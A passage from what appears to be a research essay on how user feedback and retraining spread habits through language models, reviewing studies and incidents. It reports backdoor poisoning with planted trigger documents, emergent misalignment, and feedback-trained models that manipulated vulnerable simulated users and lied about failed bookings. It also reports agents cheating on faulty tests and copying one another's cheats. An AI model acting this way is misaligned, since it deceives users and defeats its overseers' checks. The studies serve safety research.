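Other research supports the idea that the number of planted examples can matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch and mixed harmful documents into their training text. They wanted to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was a phrase that made the model write gibberish.

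Planting 100 documents didn't work, but planting 250 did, in every size of model from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of their training data. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

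Local share helps to explain this too. If nobody else uses the trigger phrase, the planted documents are the only evidence of what should follow it, however much clean text surrounds them. The results therefore don't show that 250 thumbs-ups could change what a chatbot tells everyone about vaccines, since its training data already includes an enormous amount of text on that subject. The experiments also used whole documents or written answers, which give an attacker much more control than ratings do.

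Later training can weaken what an attacker has planted. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues kept training a model on clean text, and the backdoor slowly faded. They didn't test whether backdoors survive the full training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) offers some evidence from models whose training text contained planted public comments favouring one of two rival names. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. It is encouraging that the larger models kept less, but all three are tiny by current standards.

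### When dilution makes things worse

Adding clean data can even strengthen a planted behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) names this effect after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model's output can carry faint traces of its behaviour, which a copy of the same model can learn in training. When the researchers trained a fresh copy on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if a message mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

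Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the 5,000 planted lists, the name Michael and the task of listing numbers always occur together, so either could be the cue for German, and training tends to link German to the task. The ordinary lists involve the same task without German, which rules out the task and leaves the name. In a fleet, other people's normal conversations could provide this sort of contrast and so help a model learn exactly when a planted habit applies.

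The effect extends beyond hidden traces. The team also trained a model to answer 600 requests from Michael with obsolete bird names. After training on these alone, the model wrote in a nineteenth-century manner in 8% of its later replies to Michael. When the training data also included 20,000 modern bird names for other users, it did so in 72% of them.

Extra clean data slightly weakened the false news, made little difference to the fine-tuned backdoors, and greatly strengthened the German habit. The kind of clean data seems to matter. Clarke and colleagues saw the strongest effect when the clean examples closely matched the planted ones in task and format but lacked the trigger, while unrelated examples weakened it. They trained on written examples, and the habits they planted appeared mostly when the trigger was present. Nobody has yet shown the same effect with thumbs-up ratings in a live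 product, but these results make it less reassuring that a model has many other users.

### When one user supplies all the feedback

At the far end of the scale, where one person's local share is 100%, a model can change very quickly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no ratings because it learns from whatever the user writes next. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The method calculates the probability the model gave each word of its answer, then repeats the calculation with the complaint included. Training then lowers the future probability of words that the complaint made less probable and raises that of words it made more probable. In this example, the model learns to keep the "yes" and drop the rest of the sentence.

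The researchers tried this on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, using a second model to simulate a user who likes short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, the updated model's summaries suited that user better than the original model's in over 85% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. After 200 interactions, they did so in over 95%. In another run, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon adapted to them.

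This test was easy in some ways, because the user was perfectly consistent, the lesson was about style, and the same model played the user and judged the results. Real people are less consistent. When the team trained a somewhat larger model on about 50,000 interactions from 14,000 real conversations, its score on a standard test of how well it answers requests rose only from 49.3% to 51.9%. The two tests measure different things, but many users who want different things would probably change a model less than one user who always wants the same thing.

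Learning a person's taste in 50 messages is useful in a private copy of a model. It would be riskier in a shared model that updated itself after every few conversations, since one person can send 50 messages in an evening. If only one person were writing to it in Faroese that evening, their taste could become its style for every Faroese speaker by the morning. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen, because it never mixed that user's messages with anyone else's. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour. The method would also learn from people who have never pressed a rating button.

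## Why does a habit taught by some users appear with others?

A habit spreads because an update changes weights that the model uses in every conversation. A developer may intend playful answers only for people who chose a playful chatbot, but ordinary training doesn't limit them to those people. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that standard fine-tuning makes a behaviour more likely in the training setting but doesn't constrain what the model does in other settings.

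A made-up model with only two weights shows how a lesson can escape. Suppose a chatbot has a playful mode, and its chance of mentioning a goblin depends on a score:

score in playful mode = s + p

score in every other mode = s

At first s is −5 and p is 0, so the chatbot mentions goblins in 0.7% of its answers in every mode. The developer then rewards goblins in playful mode only. Raising s helps there just as much as raising p, so training raises both equally. If the total goes up by four, s ends at −3 and p at 2. The chatbot now mentions goblins in 27% of its playful answers, where the score is −1, and in 4.7% of the rest, where it is −3. Goblins are therefore seven times as common outside playful mode as they were before, although no one rewarded them there.

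If other users gave goblins a thumbs-down, training could push s back to −5 and raise p to 4. Goblins would then be common in playful mode and as rare as before everywhere else. Real models have billions of weights and no neat division between modes, but in them too, training in one mode can change some weights that affect behaviour in others.

### OpenAI's goblins

Something like this happened in ChatGPT, as OpenAI explained on 29 April 2026. The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem very alarming at the time, since a rare word can still be rare after its use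 nearly triples.

The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. Users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which added a system prompt telling the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives each group's rate, relative to the ChatGPT average:

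Nerdy responses: 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.34

A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response, on average.

That doesn't prove that training was responsible. The prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used Codex to compare answers with and without creatures that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures. A difference in subject can't explain this, because the tasks were the same.

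OpenAI also tracked how often the language model mentioned the creatures over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In the two-weight model, equal proportional rises from low starting rates would mean that training raised s and hardly changed p. On that reading, the language model mostly learned to mention goblins more in general, and very little of what it learned was specific to the Nerdy prompt.

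Reused answers gave the habit a second way to spread. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

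If an example loses its Nerdy prompt at step four, a joke written for that setting becomes an example of a good answer in any setting. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Getting rid of the goblins

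OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured these mentions and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the drawing GPT-5.5 made when OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked it for a unicorn in text characters, which looked more like a goblin.

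OpenAI added an instruction for Codex not to mention goblins and similar creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". This suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the habit back.

The behaviour came from a reward that OpenAI had designed for a minority setting, not from votes by a few users, so the case does not show how many thumbs-ups it takes to change a model. It does show that a behaviour rewarded for a setting that produced one response in 40 can reach people who never chose that setting, and can outlast it. Ratings from the users of such a setting could presumably spread a habit in the same way, because training uses a reward the same way wherever it came from. OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear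 how much of the spread came directly from that reward and how much from reused answers.

### A habit that stayed with a few users

A model can also learn to reserve a habit for the people who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on feedback from simulated users. They used four kinds of conversation:

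- In "therapy-talk", the user describes a problem such as gambling or smoking and is tempted to give in to it.
- In "booking-assistance", the model tries to book a ticket or a table, but the booking system fails. The user can't see the error.
- In "action-advice", the user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication, and later tells the model how it went.
- In "political-questions", the user hints at a political opinion and asks for the model's view.

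Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on these conversations with KTO, the method Hilel and colleagues used to plant false facts. They then repeated the process with each updated model.

At first, bad behaviour could win over every simulated user. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful plans and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

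The researchers then made therapy-talk more realistic. Only 2% of users were now manipulable, meaning they gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model also saw notes about each user, like those a chatbot might keep in its memory, and the notes on manipulable users described them as easily led. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and to give the other 98% sensible advice.

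In one test, a restaurant owner called Mateo asked for help with his anger after shouting at his staff and snapping at his wife. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the model offered to help him find the causes. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him to yell more often.

Whether the habit spread depended on who else was giving feedback. The table shows the average ratings out of 10 that different simulated users gave the model.

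| Users in therapy-talk training | Manipulable users | Other therapy-talk users | Users asking political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| All manipulable | 8.6 | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| 2% manipulable | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.6 |

When all the feedback came from manipulable users, the model also gave harmful encouragement to people who didn't want it, whose ratings fell sharply. It also became much better at pleasing users who asked political questions, although it had not trained on any such questions. Those users rewarded agreement, so pleasing them more was not necessarily an improvement. When 98% of the feedback came from other users, neither change occurred. The model still became more pleasing to manipulable users, though less so than when it had trained only on them.

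### How clearly the model can tell users apart

The notes made this easy by practically labelling the manipulable users, so Williams and colleagues tried weaker clues, with half of the users manipulable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for manipulable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use the descriptions of gullibility. A model can therefore learn from a clue that has no sensible connection to gullibility, as long as the clue reliably predicts the rating.

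The researchers also removed the notes. In the two hardest versions, the users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the model had to rely largely on what they wrote next. With such poor clues, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, who would have marked the behaviour down.

These figures probably depend on how many users are manipulable, as Williams and colleagues point out. Suppose, for illustration, that harmful encouragement earns 1 point from a manipulable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. If the model can't tell them apart and a share m of users is manipulable, the average reward is

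m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

This is positive only if more than half of users are manipulable. At 2% it is −0.96, so training would discourage the behaviour with all users. If the model can't distinguish a small group from other users, the majority's ratings will therefore probably outweigh the group's, provided that the majority rates the same behaviour. If the model can recognise the group, it can get good ratings from both by behaving differently with each.

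The simplest cases look like this:

| Can the model tell the groups apart? | Do other users' ratings oppose the habit? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The habit stays mostly with the group that rewards it |
| Yes | No | It may spread, especially to similar settings |
| No | Yes | The side with more weight in the ratings wins for everyone |
| No | No | It spreads to everyone |

The blind users who dislike tables could fall into any of these rows. A chatbot can't see that someone is using a screen reader. If they press thumbs-down without explaining, the many people who like tables will outvote them, and they will keep getting tables. If they mention the screen reader, the model can learn to drop tables only for them. If only they have rated answers on a subject, a sighted newcomer who asks about it may not get a table either.

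Other users can rate a habit down only after they have seen it. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only to Nerdy answers, so that reward could not penalize mentions of goblins in other answers.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and the conversations were unusually well suited to manipulation. For instance, the booking system nearly always failed. But harmful behaviour also emerged when they trained larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, on feedback from manipulable users.

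The behaviour was also hard to prevent. Mixing in safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk people out of booking. The model trained with 2% manipulable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, since those tests don't include the notes that set off its bad behaviour.

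### Why similar settings share habits

A habit also spreads more easily between settings that the model represents in similar ways. Zhao and colleagues tested this partly because of the goblins. They took two small models and taught them four habits: mentioning goblins, praising a user's proposed answer before checking it, cheating on coding tests and keeping their reasoning short. They taught each habit under 15 different system prompts, training a separate copy each time, which made 120 trained models in all. They then measured how narrowly each habit had been learned:

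narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before training, the researchers had also measured how much each system prompt changed the model's internal activity, compared with no system prompt. The larger the change, the more the habit tended to stay limited to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

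After training under "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. After training under more distinctive prompts, the rates were 63.8% under those prompts and 0.4% under others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays unless told otherwise, and that this persona influences every other character it plays. In their account, training in a setting close to the default changes this shared persona, while training in an unusual setting mostly changes the model's behaviour in that setting.

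This makes the spread in ChatGPT harder to explain, since a nerdy mentor is a distinctive character. One of the researchers' prompts used the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and when the habit of mentioning goblins was taught under it, the mentions were 61.9 percentage points more common there than elsewhere. Based on that result, the habit should have stayed within the Nerdy personality in ChatGPT too.

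A model's training history may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins, first with no system prompt and then under a distinctive one. Afterwards, it mentioned goblins in 68.0% of its answers under other prompts. The first stage alone had produced 46.4%, so the second added about 22 percentage points outside its own setting. The same second-stage training on a fresh model had produced only 0.4%. If reused answers had already led ChatGPT to mention goblins sometimes by default, later Nerdy training might have spread the habit further. That would fit OpenAI's account, though nobody has tested it on ChatGPT itself.

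Habits learned through reinforcement learning can also persist despite instructions against them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on coding problems with a loophole that let it write its own test and pass automatically. The training prompt described the model as an expert programmer and asked for correct code. After training, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. Adding a training penalty for departing from the original default behaviour almost eliminated the cheating. This is one of several methods for limiting an update to the situations it was meant for.

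In all of these experiments, a fixed system prompt marked the setting. Users are rarely identified so clearly. They differ in vocabulary, subject and how much they explain, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether similarity works the same way for these differences.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Evidence of spread comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly at one narrow task also behaves badly at unrelated ones. A model is "misaligned" when its behaviour conflicts with human values or with what its developers intended. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.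 It also gave misaligned answers, some of which recommended that AI enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model.

The effect depends on what the examples imply as well as what they contain. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the first experiments, in which most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. It also reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misbehaviour broader. This could matter for a fleet, where the same bad habit may earn rewards in several unrelated jobs.

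Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models trained on harmful examples also tended to behave worse on requests that were more similar to those examples. They used the original model's internal activity to measure the distance between 822 test requests and the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between this distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73. That figure is based on averages of small groups of requests, which removes a lot of noise, so predictions for a single request would be less reliable. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, reduced the misbehaviour by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before training helped to predict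 where it would misbehave afterwards.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some think the training makes the model play a bad character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this view. It describes a pattern of activity that is present before fine-tuning and common to models trained on four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking that pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Li and colleagues object that a model told to act evil doesn't show the same consistent link between distance and misbehaviour, so a general change of character can't fully explain the effect. Both findings could be right if training strengthens something the model already had, especially for requests that resemble the examples.

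The size of the effect is also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is sensitive to minor features of the data, such as answer length. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The 20% figure is therefore better evidence that narrow lessons can spread than of how far they usually spread.

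These experiments also differ from fleet learning because they mostly trained models on written examples of bad behaviour, with little or nothing to balance them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) came closer to fleet learning by mixing good and bad examples. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and 80% were safe recipes without fish. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

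The effect was stronger when the training data mixed 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary helpful conversation. When prompted to answer in a format that resembled the code examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without that prompt, the rates were below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1.

The good examples seem to have taught the models in which contexts to behave well, much as the 98% of ordinary users did in Williams and colleagues' study. But the models learned a different boundary from the one a person would have drawn. The bad recipes taught GPT-4o something about fish in general, so the habit was absent from ordinary conversation but still appeared with people who had never asked for a recipe.

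## Can a habit strengthen itself once it is in use?

A habit can strengthen itself if using it produces more evidence in its favour or more examples for other copies to follow. Suppose a chatbot puts proverbs in 1% of its answers. If people rate those answers highly, if the developer saves them as training examples, or if other agents read and imitate them, the next version may use proverbs in 2%. There are then twice as many answers with proverbs to rate, save and imitate. Feedback can also make a system drop a useful habit because the habit was working.

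### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is the best-documented case in a real product. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learned from what customers said after something went wrong. For example, Alexa sometimes transcribed a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons" and found nothing. Many customers then tried again more clearly. The system detected this pattern and began replacing "play maj and dragons" with "play imagine dragons" before Alexa interpreted the request.

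The team pooled three months of anonymised requests from millions of customers and grouped them into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the last. They counted a session as a failure if the customer ended it by saying something like "stop", or if Alexa couldn't carry out the final request. They counted every other session as a success, assuming that customers who said nothing more were satisfied.

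They then calculated how likely customers were to move from one request to another and how often each request succeeded. In simplified form, the score for a rewrite was

score = chance that customers move on to the new request × chance that the new request succeeds

Suppose Alexa transcribes requests from 100 customers as "play theme". Twenty are happy with the result, 60 then say "play team by lorde", and 20 give up. If 90% of the new requests succeed, rewriting "play theme" as "play team by lorde" scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Leaving the request unchanged scores 0.2, so the system adopts the rewrite.

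The system updated its table of rewrites every day, and Alexa used the same table for every customer. In an A/B test of over two weeks, the rewrites reduced defects by more than 30% on the requests they changed. A separate model identified defects by estimating when a customer was dissatisfied. Among rewrites with a clear effect, about 12 helped for each one that made the result worse.

One bad rewrite changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the original request may have failed for part of the three months, so customers asked for something similar instead. The system would then have treated their second choice as a correction. A separate check at Amazon blocked rewrites that did worse than the original request.

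### When a rewrite hides its own success

Two years later, another Amazon team showed that the system began to credit the wrong requests once its own rewrites were in use (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*). The older system kept learning from customers' requests and reactions, but its model of each session left out the rewrite. In the paper's example, if "play theme" led to the right song after being rewritten, the system credited the original request.

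Using the invented figures again, suppose the rewrite satisfies 85 of every 100 customers.

| Stage | Satisfied customers | How "play theme" looks in the data | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 20 of 100 | It usually fails | Adds the rewrite |
| Rewrite in use | 85 of 100 | It usually succeeds | Drops the rewrite |
| Rewrite dropped | 20 of 100 | It usually fails again | Adds the rewrite again |

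The system could drop a habit because the problem it fixed no longer appears, like a patient who stops taking blood-pressure tablets because their blood pressure is normal. The system needs time to gather enough new evidence before each change, so customers could get the right song for a while, lose it and then get it back.

Amazon could avoid this by always including the rewrite in the session, but that creates the opposite error. Suppose "play la da dee" works well until the system wrongly starts changing it to "play lady". In the data, "play la da dee" is now always followed by "play lady", as though the first request had failed and the second were a better version of it, so the bad rewrite strengthens itself. Alexa no longer acts on the original request, so new sessions can't show that it works. Customers have to say something more specific, such as "play la da dee by cody simpson", to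 get what they wanted. Ponnusamy and colleagues warn that the system would be slow to correct this mistake and might never do so.

Their repair compares what happens when Alexa rewrites a request with what happens when it leaves the same request alone. From the two success rates, the system calculates α, the probability that rewriting works better. If α is high, it includes the rewrite in the session, so "play team by lorde" gets the credit it deserves. If α is low, it mostly ignores the rewrite and links the original request directly to whatever the customer said next. The weight on that direct link is

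weight = 1 − α² × ρ

where ρ, a number from 0 to 1, depends on how closely the rewrite matches the customer's next request in spelling and sound. If ρ is 1, the weight is 0.19 for a rewrite with an α of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with an α of 0.1.

In tests on labelled examples, the older system got worse over time even though Amazon kept retraining it on new feedback, while the repaired system improved. Amazon then tried the repaired system on live customers in six languages for nearly six weeks. It produced fewer defects than the older system, with reductions ranging from 22.73% in German to 31.22% in French. Some of this gain may have come from another change, a better way of learning from requests that take several turns to complete.

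A long record of success can still protect a rewrite that has gone bad. If a rewrite with 90,000 successes and 10,000 failures began failing every time, it would take another 80,000 failures to bring its overall success rate down to 50%. Ponnusamy and colleagues propose giving recent feedback more weight, and in the meantime they rely on other checks that update more often. They also acknowledge that, for rare requests, the system may follow whichever group of customers happens to be larger in that round of learning.

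### Training on the model's own answers

Developers can also strengthen a habit by training a model on answers that an earlier version wrote, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. How fast it grows depends on how much of the new data consists of reused answers and how strongly the selection process favours the habit. A simple model is

growth per round = reused share × selection factor + other share × 1

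Suppose half of the new training data is reused answers, and an answer with a proverb is 1.6 times as likely to be selected for reuse as one without. If the other half of the data leaves the habit at its current rate, each round multiplies that rate by 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3. After five rounds, a habit that began in 1% of answers appears in 3.7%. If answers with a proverb were instead 0.8 times as likely to be selected, each round would multiply the rate by 0.9, and the habit would gradually fade.

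The other half of the data matters just as much. If it consisted of similar answers by people who never use proverbs, the rate of proverbs would be multiplied by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 each round. It would fall to about a third of its original level in five rounds, even though the selection process still favoured proverbs. A developer who replaced that human writing with more of the model's own answers could turn a fading habit into a growing one without changing how answers are selected.

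This model assumes that each new version reproduces the mix of habits in its training data, and it works only while the habit is rare. Real training can exaggerate a habit or fail to reproduce it. But the model shows why frequent updates matter. At 6% growth per round, a habit takes about 12 rounds to double, which is a year with monthly updates but two and a half days with updates every five hours.

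Selection can also favour changes that make a system worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a process that tries several changes, tests them on a fresh set of examples and keeps the best if it appears to beat the current version. Even if every change is slightly harmful, one will sometimes look like an improvement by chance because the test is imperfect. This is more likely when the process tries more changes. If each change lowers quality by 0.2 points and the process accepts a change in half of its rounds, quality falls by an average of 0.1 points per round, even though every accepted change showed a gain in testing. Larger tests make these mistakes less common.

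### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer might try to stop the proverbs by deleting every answer that contains one before training the next model, but that may not always be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues used the same effect when they taught a model to answer in German by training it on lists of numbers.

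van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal or person and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the lists. For comparison, they trained another copy on lists from a model that had received no such instruction.

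When the teacher had been told to love Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the comparison student. The lists showed little sign of the teacher's preference. In a test with a panda-loving teacher, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's lists from ordinary ones.

The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, and a third model, Ministral-8B, showed almost none. When the teacher's favourite animal was the dog, elephant or tiger, the Qwen student became less likely to name it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that researchers see the effect most consistently when the teacher and student derive from the same model. Successive versions of a deployed chatbot often meet that condition.

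Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give a stronger reason for doubt. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They found that subliminal learning was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

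It is hard to say what this means for a fleet. An agent like Cursor's Composer, whose updates change all of its weights, may be less vulnerable. But many copies of a product run under the same system prompt, and sharing a prompt usually made the effect stronger. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, but they used a training service whose methods are not public, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there. All of these teachers had instructions to be obsessed with something, and the occasional use of a proverb would probably have a weaker effect.

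### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up a habit from one another while their weights stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions were to report any task it couldn't complete as specified and not to tailor its code to the tests. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by making its code recognise the test and return the wrong answer the test required.

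Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents whose record included an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

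Even in teams without a planted cheater, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team members with an empty record and without the sentence.

In later experiments, Vaid controlled what the record contained. As the number of accepted cheats in it went from zero to one to three, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% to 100% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% to 94% for GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% to 68% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Each agent that copies a cheat can therefore make the next agent more likely to copy it.

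The "accepted" label seems to act as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But rejection didn't stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then had a cheat in their record cheated too. This may be because the cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code always fails.

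Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% were cheating after three rounds. In a separate experiment, warnings worked much less well when the cheat in the record was labelled "accepted". With that label, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

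The habit weakened outside the conversation in which it began. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for other agents. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. A permanent shared record or training on accepted work might keep the habit going, but Vaid tested neither over the long term.

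The tasks were also artificial. Honest work could never pass, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the models' ranking may depend on the task.

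Something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found it could redefine the symbols in an unproven conjecture to make it trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fakes. It can be hard to tell how much agents influence one another in such cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used a message board to share ways of cheating, and points out that they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

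### One user's note, another user's answer

A harmless note can spread in the same way. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. It saves each question and solution in a shared memory and uses them as examples when a similar question comes up. In one case, a user asked for the five most frequent lab tests and added that, for their team's dashboard, microbiology cultures should count as lab tests. A later user asked the same question but didn't want that rule.

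The researchers wrote 34 such conventions for two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace. They paired each one with up to three related tasks that the agent could complete correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. With the convention in shared memory, the result changed in 60% of runs on one database, 71% on the other and 57% in Slack. On one of the databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so users would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

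Yang and colleagues then had a language model remove personal preferences and local rules from each entry before saving it. This worked well in Slack, where the rate fell from 57% to 6%. On the databases the rate fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the model removed the description of a convention but left the code that followed it. For instance, if a user had asked for rounded costs, the entry might no longer mention rounding, but the code would still round them.

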